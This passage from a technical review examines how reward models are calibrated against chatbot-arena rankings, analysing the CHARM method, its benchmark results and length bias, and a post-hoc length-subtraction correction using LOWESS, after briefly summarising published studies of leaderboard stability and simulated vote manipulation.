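These deletions are a worst case. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports that changing up to 30 votes at random barely moved the overall ranking. Making one model overtake another by more than the confidence intervals allowed took on average 13 times as many targeted changes as reversing their order. So the fragility is mostly in the order of nearly tied models. Arena now shows the best and worst rank that each model's confidence interval allows. Calibration uses the gap between two scores, and if that gap is one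 point, it hardly matters which model is ahead.

Deliberate manipulation can do more damage. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, simulated attacks on a public set of about 100,000 arena votes covering 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 dishonest votes raised some models by up to 20 places, and fewer than 2,000 could raise a model by two or three. Many of these votes were in battles without the favoured model, which can still help it because a model's score depends on its opponents' scores. Adding ten copies of a carefully chosen rival raised one model from 19th to 4th. Combining several methods produced gains of up to 45 places.

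The simulations used stored votes, so they don't show how many false votes would get past the live site's defences. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. The leaderboard is also far larger now, and a tenth of its votes in November 2026 would be more than 900,000, although the ranking of a new model with only a thousand votes would be much easier to change.

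### What an error does to a win rate

For calibration, an error in arena points matters only through the win rate it implies. Suppose two models are equally good, but one has a score 30 points too high. The arena formula gives

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−30/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.841) = 0.543

so the expected win rate is about 54% when it should be 50%. On a reward model's scale the error is 30/174, or 0.17. The next table applies the same formula to other errors, again for two equally good models.

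| Source of the error | Arena points | Expected win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best of 50 tests, LMArena's estimate | 11 | 51.6% |
| Gap between identical Aya copies | 17 | 52.4% |
| The example above | 30 | 54.3% |
| Answers one standard deviation longer | 43 | 56.2% |
| Higher figure from the selection simulation | 100 | 64.0% |

The figure of 43 points comes from the arena's length coefficient and assumes that all of the measured effect is bias.

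An error of 30 points can arise by chance when models are new. With 1,000 votes each, the minimum for the leaderboard, the measured gap between two equally good models has a standard error of about 16 points, so a 30-point gap is just inside the 95% range. With 10,000 votes each, that range shrinks to about 10 points either way. More votes don't reduce the 43 points that come from length, because the new voters also prefer long answers.

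## CHARM: how reward scores are fitted to arena win rates

CHARM (CHatbot Arena calibrated Reward Modeling) relabels a reward model's training pairs using the win rate that two arena scores imply. Zhu and colleagues developed it after finding that popular reward models score some policy models' answers higher than human votes justify, which they call model preference bias.

### The overrated models

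CHARM collected the answers of 24 policy models to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts and scored them with five reward models. Policy models with higher arena scores generally received higher average rewards, with a strong correlation for all five reward models. A few policy models were far off the trend, most clearly Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO. Researchers at Princeton made this small model by tuning Google's Gemma 2 with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference copy of the starting model. Some reward models gave it higher average scores than they gave to models ranked well above it in the arena.

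AlpacaEval's AI judge overrated it too. Its arena score was 1,216, against 1,250 for GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's baseline, so users would be expected to prefer its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's about 45% of the time. But the judge gave it a length-controlled win rate of 72.4%, while GPT-4o, which had a higher arena score of 1,285, got 57.5%.

The way Princeton trained the model probably explains this. According to Meng, Xia and Chen's *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card*, it was trained on gemma2-ultrafeedback-armorm, a set of answers ranked by the reward model ArmoRM. The policy model therefore learned to write what one reward model scores highly, and other reward models may well give high scores to some of the same traits. When Zhu and colleagues scored all 228 models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, small preference-tuned models were prominent among the top 60. Many of the 228 have no arena score,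 so it is impossible to measure exactly how overrated they are, but it would be surprising if models with about 7 billion parameters really outperformed the best commercial ones.

Length is probably not the main reason for SimPO's high scores. The 72.4% win rate is already length-controlled, and *SimPO* (Meng, 2024) reports gains over rival methods without a substantial increase in answer length. Reward models may therefore overrate this model, CHARM's main test case, because of some other feature of its writing.

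### From arena scores to new labels

The method needs an overvalued model O and a reference model R. Zhu and colleagues mostly used Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO as O and GPT-4o-mini as R. They drew 20,000 prompts at random from Preference700K, which combines preference data from eight sources, and had both models answer every prompt. The reward model then scored each answer, giving scores s_O,i and s_R,i for prompt i.

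The target comes from the arena scores, E_O and E_R:

P(O) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_R − E_O)/400)) = P(win) + 0.5 · P(tie)

The second half of the equation handles ties. The arena counts a tie as half a win for each side, whereas a reward model almost never gives two different answers the same score. If O wins 30% of votes, ties 24% and loses 46%, splitting the ties evenly gives 42% wins and 58% losses. This keeps O's expected score at 0.42 and gives a win rate that can be compared with how often a reward model scores O's answers higher.

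The reward model's own version of the win rate is the average Bradley-Terry probability over the N prompts, where σ is the sigmoid function:

P̂(O) = (1/N) · Σ σ(s_O,i − s_R,i)

If P̂(O) is above P(O), the reward model overrates O. CHARM then looks for a single number Δ, the offset, to add to all of O's scores. It chooses the Δ that minimises

[(1/N) · Σ σ(s_O,i + Δ − s_R,i) − P(O)]²

Increasing Δ raises every term in the sum, so the average rises steadily from 0 to 1 and equals the target at exactly one value of Δ. Zhu and colleagues find this value by repeated small updates. Because there is only one unknown, this takes almost no computation compared with generating the 40,000 answers.

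CHARM then relabels each prompt's pair of answers by comparing s_O,i + Δ with s_R,i and marking the answer with the higher score as chosen. It doesn't use the shifted scores after this step. It trains the reward model on the relabelled pairs for one epoch (one pass through the data) with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and a low learning rate.

This last step is necessary because the offset wouldn't help on its own. A reward model receives a prompt and an answer, but not the name of the model that wrote the answer. Even with the name, all the answers in reinforcement learning come from the same policy model, so adding a constant to their scores wouldn't change which ones training reinforces. The reward model has to learn from the relabelled pairs which features of the text should lower an answer's score.

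Zhu and colleagues also trained a second copy of each reward model on the same pairs with the original labels. The two copies' training data differ only in the labels that the offset flipped, so comparing the copies separates the effect of calibration from the effect of extra training.

Zhu and colleagues argue that public arena vote data contains too few battles involving small research models, such as Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, to train on directly. Each model's arena score draws on battles against many opponents, so two models' scores give an expected win rate even if the models have rarely been compared head to head.

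CHARM can also calibrate several models together. Zhu and colleagues did this with four policy models, fitting an offset for each so that the win rates between them came as close as possible to those the arena scores imply. Four models have six pairwise win rates but only three independent offsets, because adding the same amount to all four offsets doesn't change the win rates. The fit therefore usually can't match every win rate exactly. The chosen and rejected answers then come from all four models' answers.

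### A worked example

Suppose the overvalued model has an arena score of 1,200 and the reference model 1,270. The formula gives the overvalued model an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^0.175), or 40%. Suppose also that there are only four prompts, and that the overvalued model's reward minus the reference model's is 3, 2, 1 and −1 points on them.

| Pair | Difference | Probability of a win | Difference after offset | Probability after offset | Chosen answer before → after |
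| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.75 | overvalued → overvalued |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.52 | overvalued → overvalued |
| 3 | 1 | 0.73 | −0.92 | 0.28 | overvalued → reference |
| 4 | −1 | 0.27 | −2.92 | 0.05 | reference → reference |
| Average | 1.25 | 0.71 | −0.67 | 0.40 | |

The reward scores imply a win rate of 71%, and an offset of about −1.92 lowers it to the target of 40%. The offset changes only the third pair's label, so the overvalued model wins two of the four comparisons instead of three. Its win rate across these labels is therefore 50%, still above the target.

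The discrepancy arises because CHARM fits the offset to probabilities but assigns labels by direct comparison. Pair 2 adds only 0.52 of a win to the fitted average but counts as a full win in the training data. With thousands of pairs, the win rate in the labels can also fall below the target, even when the fitted average matches it exactly. If the score differences follow a normal distribution and the target is 42%, the overvalued model wins about 41% of the labels when the standard deviation of the differences is 3 points, 35% when it is 1 point, and 25% when it is half a point. CHARM could avoid this mismatch by using the shifted probabilities as training targets.

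### The Mismatch Degree

To measure model preference bias, Zhu and colleagues define the Mismatch Degree as

MD = |P̂(O) − P(O)| / max(P(O), 1 − P(O))

The denominator is the largest error possible for a given target, so the result always lies between 0 and 1. In the example it is (0.71 − 0.40)/0.60, or about 0.51.

Five reward models compared Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO with GPT-4o-mini. The arena scores imply a 42% win rate for SimPO. Rearranging the formula gives the win rates implied by the reward scores, assuming that all five reward models overrate SimPO.

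| Reward model | Mismatch Degree | Implied win rate for SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork | 0.639 | 79% |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 74% |
| Mistral | 0.528 | 73% |
| GRM | 0.508 | 71% |
| BTRM | 0.162 | 51% |

With Skywork as the reward model and GPT-4o-mini still as the reference, plain Gemma-2-9b-it had a Mismatch Degree of only 0.155. The SimPO model was trained from this one, so most of the excess must have come from the preference tuning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a Mismatch Degree of 0.032.

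The Mismatch Degree is harder to interpret when comparing reward models, because averaging probabilities makes sense only if a one-point lead means the same thing for each model. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) points out that reward scores have an arbitrary scale and that score margins are not comparable across models. On its measure of occupational bias, Eurus-RM-7B averaged about 27 points and another reward model averaged 0.002, mostly because their scales differ.

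Dividing the four differences in the worked example by ten doesn't change which response wins each pair, but it lowers the Mismatch Degree from 0.51 to 0.22. Doubling them raises it to 0.57. Dividing by ten also changes the labels. The fitted offset would be about −0.53, which is larger in size than any of the overvalued model's leads, so that model would lose all four pairs. BTRM's low figure could therefore mean that it scores SimPO more fairly or that its scores are close together. A reward model that scored all responses almost the same would also produce an implied win rate of 51%.

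A test with language models as judges shows the same ambiguity. Zhu and colleagues had six models choose between answers from DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO on 1,000 prompts. The published Mismatch Degrees imply that SimPO should have won about 29% of the time. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B clearly favoured SimPO, choosing it 662 times. Llama-3.1-8B chose it 499 times and DeepSeek-V3 500 times. Random choice would give about the same result, yet the Mismatch Degree is still 0.296, so the measure can't distinguish a judge that favours SimPO from one that can't tell good answers from bad.

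The two best judges were Qwen3-8B, which chose SimPO 233 times, and DeepSeek-R1, which chose it 213 times. Zhu and colleagues describe both as almost perfectly aligned with human preferences and suggest that training for reasoning may reduce the bias. Both judges slightly underrate SimPO, but the formula takes an absolute value, so the result doesn't show the direction of the error. DeepSeek-R1 comes from the same developer as DeepSeek-V3, so part of its small error could be a preference for a related model.

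### What a constant offset does to length bias

The offset is the same for long and short answers, and it can flip a label only if the overvalued model won by less than the offset. In the worked example, suppose the three-point lead in pair 1 came entirely from padding and the one-point lead in pair 3 came from a better answer. CHARM would then keep the wrong label in pair 1 and flip the correct label in pair 3.

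Calibration therefore changes a reward model's preference for length only if the answers in the flipped pairs differ in length, and the direction depends on which answers were longer. Suppose 4,000 of the 20,000 labels flip, and the overvalued model's answer is the longer one in 65% of those pairs. The longer answer won 2,600 of the flipped pairs before the flip and wins 1,400 afterwards, so the share of all pairs in which the longer answer is chosen falls by 6 percentage points. If the overvalued model's answers were longer in half the flipped pairs, the share wouldn't change, and if they were usually shorter, it would rise.

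The flipped pairs may contain more long answers from the overvalued model. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) tested eight AI judges, and all of them preferred the longer answer when they gave the two answers similar scores. If reward models do the same, length decides many narrow wins, which are the ones CHARM flips. For three of the eight judges, errors in the ratings of whole models also correlated with average answer length (roughly 0.3 to 0.6) after accounting for human ratings. For the other five, length didn't clearly explain which models they overrated.

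The choice of reference model also matters, because every flipped label changes the chosen answer from SimPO's to GPT-4o-mini's. During fine-tuning, the reward model can reduce its loss by learning any difference between the two models' writing, including differences unrelated to quality. GPT-4o-mini is an awkward choice because some of its votes came from length and formatting. It fell from sixth place to 11th when LMSYS controlled for style in August 2024. If its answers are more elaborate than SimPO's in the flipped pairs, CHARM could make a reward model score elaborate answers higher.

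### Do arena win rates hold on other prompts?

The 42% target is an average over the prompts that visitors typed into the arena, but CHARM applies it to prompts from Preference700K, where the human win rate could differ. Zhu and colleagues justify the comparison in general terms, noting that reward scores and arena scores correlate across models and that AlpacaEval's ranking has a 98% correlation with the arena's. But even when the correlation across many models is high, the error for one of them can be large, as it is in AlpacaEval's figure for SimPO.

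Suppose people would prefer SimPO's answers to GPT-4o-mini's 50% of the time on the Preference700K prompts. A perfectly accurate reward model would then imply a 50% win rate, and its Mismatch Degree would be (0.50 − 0.42)/0.58, or 0.14. CHARM would lower SimPO's scores and flip some correct labels. A Mismatch Degree of about 0.15, such as BTRM's for SimPO or Skywork's for plain Gemma-2-9b-it, could therefore come from a difference in prompts alone. That difference alone almost certainly can't explain Skywork's 0.639 for SimPO, because people would have to prefer SimPO to GPT-4o-mini 79% of the time on these prompts.

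The arena's prompts also change. When Arena began counting votes from battles inside ordinary chats in May 2026, it noted that these battles involve longer queries, harder prompts and more coding. A model's score on the current leaderboard is therefore based on a different mix of tasks from its score in early 2025.

CHARM's category-wise variant addresses part of this problem. GPT-5 labels the prompts by category, and CHARM fits a separate offset for each one. For coding prompts, for example, it compares the reward model's win rate with the win rate implied by coding votes. Suppose SimPO should win 50% of writing prompts and 34% of coding prompts, and the two kinds are equally common. A single offset only has to produce an average win rate of 42%, so it could underrate SimPO's writing and overrate its code.

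Using separate categories also leaves fewer votes for each target. Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO had about 10,500 votes in early 2025. In a category with a tenth as many, the standard error of its score would be about 11 points, which would change the expected win rate by less than two percentage points. That loss of precision seems acceptable for a better match between prompts. However, the offset is still constant within each category, so it is the same for long and short answers.

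### Which arena scores the authors used

CHARM's original target used ordinary arena scores, so it includes voters' preference for length and formatting. Zhu and colleagues list scores of 1,216 for Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO and 1,272 for GPT-4o-mini (1,273 in one place). Both match the ordinary scores in the early 2025 copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face.

In the same copy, style control lowers GPT-4o-mini from 34th place to 39th and raises SimPO from 66th to 62nd. A style-controlled target would therefore probably put the two models closer together and require a smaller correction. In the worked example, raising the target from 40% to 45% shrinks the offset from −1.92 to about −1.6, and the same single label still flips.

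Zhu and colleagues may have tried such a target without saying so. To test whether CHARM withstands leaderboard changes, they repeated the calibration with updated scores of 1,278 for SimPO and 1,316 for GPT-4o-mini, and the reward model's benchmark accuracy hardly changed. They attribute the new scores to the arena's continuous updates, but new votes alone seem unlikely to have narrowed the gap between the models from 57 points to 38. In June 2025, Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard*, a copy of the ordinary arena scores, listed SimPO at 1,230 and what appears from its vote count to be GPT-4o-mini at 1,285, still a gap of 55 points.

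The later adoption of style control as the default would explain the smaller gap, and the direction agrees with the changes in rank. But in July 2025 Arena also changed how it weights battles and strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and these changes could also explain the smaller gap. Whatever the cause, the updated scores raise the target only from 42% to 45%, so the test covers a small change and doesn't show what would happen with a pair of models whose gap depends heavily on style.

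Arena publishes text scores with and without style control, and a developer can fit the offset to either. If O writes longer answers and the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, fitting the offset to style-controlled scores removes the average advantage that O gets from length. But the offset also lowers the scores of O's short answers by the same amount, even though they never had that advantage.

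## What CHARM changed in accuracy, ranking agreement and style preference

Zhu and colleagues tested three versions of each of five reward models: the original, a copy retrained on its own uncalibrated labels, and a copy retrained on calibrated labels. The overvalued model was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO and the reference model was GPT-4o-mini.

On RM-Bench, the extra training alone changed the uncalibrated copies' overall accuracy by between −0.5 and +0.5 points. Most of the gains from calibration are also small, so these copies are a better baseline than the original models.

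### Accuracy on RM-Bench

The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column covers only RM-Bench's chat prompts.

| Reward model | Original | Uncalibrated labels | Calibrated labels | Chat, original → calibrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork | 69.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 | 68.7 → 73.9 |
| FsfairX | 67.7 | 67.6 | 68.5 | 62.5 → 64.5 |
| Mistral | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 60.8 → 63.2 |
| GRM | 67.9 | 68.4 | 69.0 | 63.6 → 66.2 |
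| BTRM | 66.3 | 65.8 | 66.0 | 60.0 → 60.2 |

The calibrated models gained 0.74 points on average over the originals and 0.64 over the uncalibrated copies. For two models, the choice of baseline changes the conclusion. Mistral gained half a point over the original, but so did its uncalibrated copy, so calibration added nothing overall. BTRM, which had the lowest Mismatch Degree, lost 0.3 points, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as a slight degradation after calibration. But its uncalibrated copy lost 0.5, so the extra training seems to have caused the loss, and the calibrated labels recovered a little of it.

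Most of the improvement came from chat, where the average gain was 2.5 points over either baseline. Scores in mathematics, code and safety changed by less than a point on average. RM-Bench gives its four domains equal weight, although chat has only 129 of the 1,327 prompts. If every prompt counted equally, the average gain over the originals would fall from 0.74 to about 0.35 points, and Skywork's from 1.6 to about 0.8.

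Gains of this size are hard to distinguish from the variation between training runs. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.7 points in overall RM-Bench accuracy across five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. Training a whole reward model from a chat model probably produces more variation than CHARM's single epoch at a low learning rate, but a half-point gain in one run is still weak evidence.

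Skywork's chat gain is more convincing because it appeared again after each of two changes to the procedure. Skywork scored 72.5% on chat with the updated arena scores and 73.4% when Zhu and colleagues calibrated four policy models together, compared with 68.7% originally. Overall accuracy stayed between 71.4% and 71.6%. Zhu and colleagues also report a gain from the category-wise variant.

A reward model that had only learned to prefer GPT-4o-mini's writing to Gemma's would have no obvious advantage on these chat prompts. In *RM-Bench*, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answers, with factual errors planted in the incorrect ones. But the incorrect answers are about 15% longer in the two detailed styles. In the detailed plain-text style, they average 406 tokens and the correct ones average 351. A weaker preference for length could therefore raise chat accuracy even if the model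 got no better at spotting errors.

### The Chat-Hard results

Zhu and colleagues report only the Chat-Hard results from RewardBench because scores in the other domains were close to the maximum. Mistral improved the most, from 60.5% to 65.1%, though its uncalibrated copy scored 62.5%. Skywork rose from 88.8% to 89.4%, FsfairX from 65.3% to 65.7%, and GRM from 68.4% to 68.9%, while BTRM fell from 58.1% to 57.8%. Chat-Hard has 456 prompts, so a half-point change is two or three prompts. The average gain over the uncalibrated copies was 0.6 points.

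Some of CHARM's small gains on Chat-Hard could also reflect closer agreement with OpenAI's models instead of with people. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out that GPT-4 decided which answer was correct for some Chat-Hard prompts, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. Every label that CHARM flips ends up favouring GPT-4o-mini, which is also an OpenAI model.

### Mismatch and improvement

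Zhu and colleagues propose the Mismatch Degree as a way to tell when calibration is worthwhile. They tested this by changing the policy model whose scores they shifted, while keeping Skywork as the reward model and GPT-4o-mini as the reference.

| Policy model calibrated | Mismatch Degree | Change in RM-Bench accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO | 0.639 | +1.6 |
| Gemma-2-27b-it | 0.225 | +0.6 |
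| Gemma-2-9b-it | 0.155 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.088 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.048 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.032 | −0.1 |

Across a larger set of 11 model pairs, the correlation between mismatch and gain was 0.747. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.27 to 0.93, because there are so few pairs. All 11 pairs also involve the same reward model.

Some of the correlation follows from how CHARM works. A small mismatch needs only a small offset, which flips few labels. The calibrated training set is then almost the same as the uncalibrated one, so accuracy should change little. The result supports using the Mismatch Degree to skip calibrations that would do very little. It is much weaker evidence that the measure can rank reward models by how biased they are, because the measure also depends on the spread of each model's scores.

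### Agreement with arena win rates

The most direct test of model preference bias compares the win rates implied by a reward model's scores with those expected from arena scores. Zhu and colleagues ran this test on AlpacaEval answers from 24 policy models, scoring them with Skywork before and after calibration. Calibration brought the win rates against both GPT-4o-mini and SimPO closer to the expected ones.

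For the pair used in calibration, the Mismatch Degree fell from 0.639 in the original Skywork model to 0.03. SimPO's implied win rate against GPT-4o-mini therefore fell from 79% to within two points of the 42% target. The retrained reward model must have learned to give lower scores to something in the text of SimPO's answers.

Agreement also improved in comparisons with Qwen2-72B-Instruct and mistral-large-2402, which Zhu and colleagues had not used for calibration. This is better evidence of a general effect than the fit to SimPO, but it comes from one reward model and one set of 805 prompts. Retraining may also have changed the spread of Skywork's scores, which can move implied win rates towards their targets without changing which answers win.

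The targets came from ordinary arena scores, so a reward model could match every win rate in this test and still favour longer answers as much as the voters do.

Zhu and colleagues also tried training on the votes themselves, using a public set of about 55,000 arena battles. Skywork's RM-Bench accuracy fell from 69.9% to 60.4%, and its safety accuracy fell from 95.9% to 71.7%. Voters may dislike refusals that RM-Bench counts as correct, which would explain the loss on safety. The Mismatch Degree for SimPO fell only to 0.459.

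Preferred answers in the votes also tend to be longer. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *From Lists to Emojis* that preferred answers in one such set averaged 192 words and the others 160. CHARM exposes the reward model to much less of this pattern because most of CHARM's training labels still come from the reward model's own scores. In the experiment, training Skywork for one epoch on raw votes worked badly, though a mix of votes and other preference data might have done better.

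### What the calibrated labels reward

CHARM's most informative result for length bias is a count of style features in the training pairs. For each feature, Zhu and colleagues divided the amount in the chosen answers by the amount in the rejected ones, so a ratio above 1 means the chosen answers had more of it.

| Feature | Ratio with uncalibrated labels | Ratio with calibrated labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
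| Emojis | 2.38 | 0.61 |
| Bold text | 1.24 | 0.87 |
| Length | 1.05 | 1.06 |

These ratios describe the labels the reward model trained on, not the scores it gave afterwards. The answers are the same in both columns, and only the choice of winner differs.

The reversal for emojis could come almost entirely from SimPO winning fewer pairs, even if the reward model had no preference about emojis. If only SimPO used emojis, and used them at the same rate in winning and losing answers, the ratio would equal SimPO's wins divided by its losses. A ratio of 2.38 would then mean that SimPO won 70% of the pairs, and 0.61 would mean 38%. The 38% is close to the 42% target, allowing for the gap between fitted probabilities and labels.

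But if emojis are more common in the answers that tend to lose, the reward model can still learn to score emojis lower. Zhang and colleagues showed that this kind of learning can take very little data. They added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the other was the same answer without one. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the training data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. The two answers in a CHARM pair differ in many other ways, so the pairs give a less clear signal about any one feature, but CHARM uses far more of them.

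The calibrated ratios are also below 1, so the labels went from favouring emojis and bold text to disfavouring them. This shift goes further than Arena votes support. In LMArena's regression the emoji coefficient was only slightly below zero, and in LMSYS's the coefficient for bold text was slightly positive. Penalising bold text would therefore move a reward model away from human votes on that feature, even while its win rates for whole models moved closer to them.

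At least one of the five reward models, FsfairX, had no bias towards emojis to correct. When Zhang and colleagues gave it 200 pairs of answers that were identical except for emojis, it preferred the version with emojis only 15% of the time, so labels that penalised emojis would push it further from neutral. Yet FsfairX overrated SimPO, so something other than emojis must explain those high scores. Bold text is a better candidate, since FsfairX preferred it in 95.5% of similar pairs.

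### Why the length ratio hardly moved

CHARM doesn't give a unit for length. The figures used to compute the ratio look like average lengths per answer, and a similar table by Zhang and colleagues gives lengths in words. Words and tokens should give nearly the same ratio, so the unit matters less than the averaging.

Before calibration, the chosen answers were on average only 5% longer than the rejected ones, compared with 20% in the arena votes and the 19% that Zhang and colleagues measured in Preference700K, the source of CHARM's prompts. Even so small a gap can reflect a preference for longer answers. If one answer in every pair is 20% longer than the other, a 5% average difference means that the longer answer is chosen 63% of the time. If one is 50% longer, the figure is 56%. Preferences of that size were enough to produce strong length biases in the reward models that Singhal and colleagues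 studied.

With calibrated labels, the length ratio was 1.06. Under the same two assumptions, the longer answer would win 66% or 57% of the pairs, slightly more than before. This change is too small to count as an increase, but there is no sign of a decrease. If SimPO and GPT-4o-mini wrote answers of about the same length, swapping wins between them couldn't have changed the length ratio much. There was a large difference in emoji use between their answers and almost no difference in length.

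CHARM reports no experiment in which the overvalued model wrote much longer answers than the reference model, so it is unclear whether the method can reduce length bias when the two models' answers differ mainly in length.

### Easy and hard comparisons

The benchmark results suggest what the reward models learned from these labels. A reward model that came to rely less on length and formatting should improve on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style, and might lose accuracy on the easy ones. The arrows below run from the original reward model to the calibrated one.

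| Reward model | Easy accuracy | Hard accuracy | Gap, easy minus hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork | 88.4 → 89.4 | 47.5 → 49.3 | 40.9 → 40.1 |
| FsfairX | 86.5 → 87.5 | 44.9 → 45.4 | 41.6 → 42.1 |
| Mistral | 88.3 → 89.5 | 37.5 → 36.3 | 50.8 → 53.2 |
| GRM | 82.2 → 84.9 | 49.6 → 48.3 | 32.6 → 36.6 |
| BTRM | 90.7 → 92.1 | 37.1 → 34.8 | 53.6 → 57.3 |

Easy accuracy rose for all five models, while hard accuracy fell for three. Compared with the uncalibrated copies, hard accuracy fell for four of the five, by 3.7 points for Mistral. The gap between easy and hard accuracy narrowed only for Skywork. Overall accuracy rose because the calibrated models did better when style favoured the correct answer and when the styles matched.

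This is the opposite of what a correction for length bias should produce. Wang and colleagues got the expected pattern by reweighting each training pair according to its estimated effect on RM-Bench losses and retraining the reward model. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% and easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, which cut the gap from 45 points to 17. Overall accuracy barely changed, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points. Their method targeted RM-Bench's easy and hard losses directly, which gave it a large advantage over CHARM on this test. Even so, CHARM should have raised hard accuracy, but it lowered it by an average of 0.5 points.

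The gap widened even though the calibrated labels disfavoured bold text. GPT-4o's default style may explain this. GPT-4o wrote RM-Bench's original answers in its usual detailed, formatted style, then removed the formatting or shortened them. Calibration rewards GPT-4o-mini's writing over SimPO's. If that trained the reward models to favour the usual style of OpenAI's models, they would score the original versions above the shortened ones regardless of accuracy.

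Hard accuracy mixes the effects of length and formatting, and how severely it tests length depends on the domain. On chat prompts, the concise correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed incorrect ones more than 400, while on code the averages are 503 and 623. A fall in average hard accuracy therefore can't establish that length bias grew. But neither the training labels nor the benchmark provides evidence that CHARM reduced it, and the overall influence of style appears to have increased for four of the five reward models.

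### The DPO test

Zhu and colleagues also used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs labelled by the reward model, once with labels from before calibration and once with labels from after. They tested both models on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as including a keyword or staying under a word limit. With calibration, accuracy on individual instructions rose from 72.06% to 74.46%, which corresponds to 601 and 621 of 834 instructions. Accuracy on whole prompts, allowing for small formatting slips, rose by 2.77 points, or 15 of 541 prompts. Sampling error on a single score of this kind is about two points, so the gains are encouraging but far from conclusive.

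IFEval is a weak test of length bias because a padded answer passes as easily as a concise one unless the prompt sets a length limit. The test didn't record the length of the policy models' answers, so calibration could have made them longer or shorter without affecting the reported results.

Zhang and colleagues made the measurement that is missing here, but for formatting. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO, generated one answer to each AlpacaEval prompt, and counted how many answers contained bold text or lists. Both became more common after training, even when the reward model had learned from data with every such answer removed. Near-balanced labels therefore don't guarantee that the policy model's style will stay the same.

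Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version of this point. Two policy models with different starting points can respond differently to the same corrected reward model, so a score on a fixed set of answers cannot establish that a correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing with at least two starting policies and recording changes in length, expressed confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). By that standard, CHARM's RM-Bench and win-rate results are incomplete evidence, and its DPO test only partly meets it.

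### Independent evidence

No independent replication of CHARM appears to have been published as of December 2026. Other researchers have found related biases, which makes the problem more credible but doesn't show that CHARM's remedy works. Malik and colleagues scored answers from eight policy models to 977 prompts and found that reward models give slightly higher scores to answers from the model they were built on, or from its family. This bias can't explain the high scores for SimPO, a Gemma-based model, because none of CHARM's five reward models was built on a Gemma model.

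*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that newer reward models also respond to the writing styles of particular models. Several of these reward models penalise long answers, so calibrating them to a human ranking would reduce length bias only if it raised the scores of long answers.

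## Post-hoc calibration: subtracting the length trend from reward scores

Older reward models tend to overrate long answers and several newer ones underrate them, so a correction for length should work in both directions. The length subtraction that Huang and colleagues proposed lowers the scores of longer answers relative to shorter ones where the typical reward rises with length, and raises them where it falls. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. Arena rankings are used only afterwards, to check the corrected scores.

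### Reward as quality plus a length term

Huang and colleagues write the reward of an answer x as

r(x) = r*(x) + b(length of x)

where r* is the reward the answer deserves and b is a bonus or penalty that depends only on its length in characters. The difference between two answers' rewards is then

r(x₁) − r(x₂) = [r*(x₁) − r*(x₂)] + [b(length₁) − b(length₂)]

Calibration means estimating the part in the second bracket and subtracting it. This requires three assumptions. The independence assumption is that answers of any two lengths have the same true quality on average. The density assumption is that the batch contains enough answers of every length. The smoothness assumption is that b changes slowly with length, so that answers of 1,000 and 1,020 characters get nearly the same bonus.

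If all three hold, differences in quality cancel out in the averages. The average reward at each length is then b plus a constant, which disappears when we compare two answers.

### From local averages to LOWESS

For each answer, the simpler version of the method averages the rewards of all answers in the batch whose length is within a distance d of that answer's length. Huang and colleagues set d to a quarter of the average length difference between paired answers, and they leave a pair uncorrected if fewer than ten answers are within that distance.

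Suppose a prompt has two answers, A and B, and each has just two neighbours of similar length, written for other prompts.

| Answer | Length | Reward | Neighbours' rewards | Local average | Corrected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 500 | 1.9 | 0.4 and 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| B | 2,000 | 2.8 | 2.3 and 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.3 |

Before the correction, B leads A by 0.9 points, which gives B a 71% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry formula. But answers of B's length typically score 1.5 points more than answers of A's length. After subtracting this difference, A leads by 0.6 points and has a 65% chance of winning, because A is further above the average for its length than B is.

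The length window d is hard to choose because a small one leaves too few answers to average and a large one blurs the trend. Local averages are also biased at the ends of the length range. If rewards rise with length, the shortest answers have only longer, higher-scoring neighbours, so their local average is too high.

LOWESS (locally weighted scatterplot smoothing), a technique from 1979, reduces both problems by fitting a straight line around each answer:

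1. For each answer, take the fraction f of the batch closest to it in length.
2. Weight each of these neighbours by (1 − (distance/D)³)³, where D is the distance to the farthest one. A neighbour halfway out gets a weight of 0.67, and one three quarters of the way out gets 0.19.
3. Fit a straight line to the neighbours' rewards by weighted least squares. The line's height at the answer's own length is the estimated trend.
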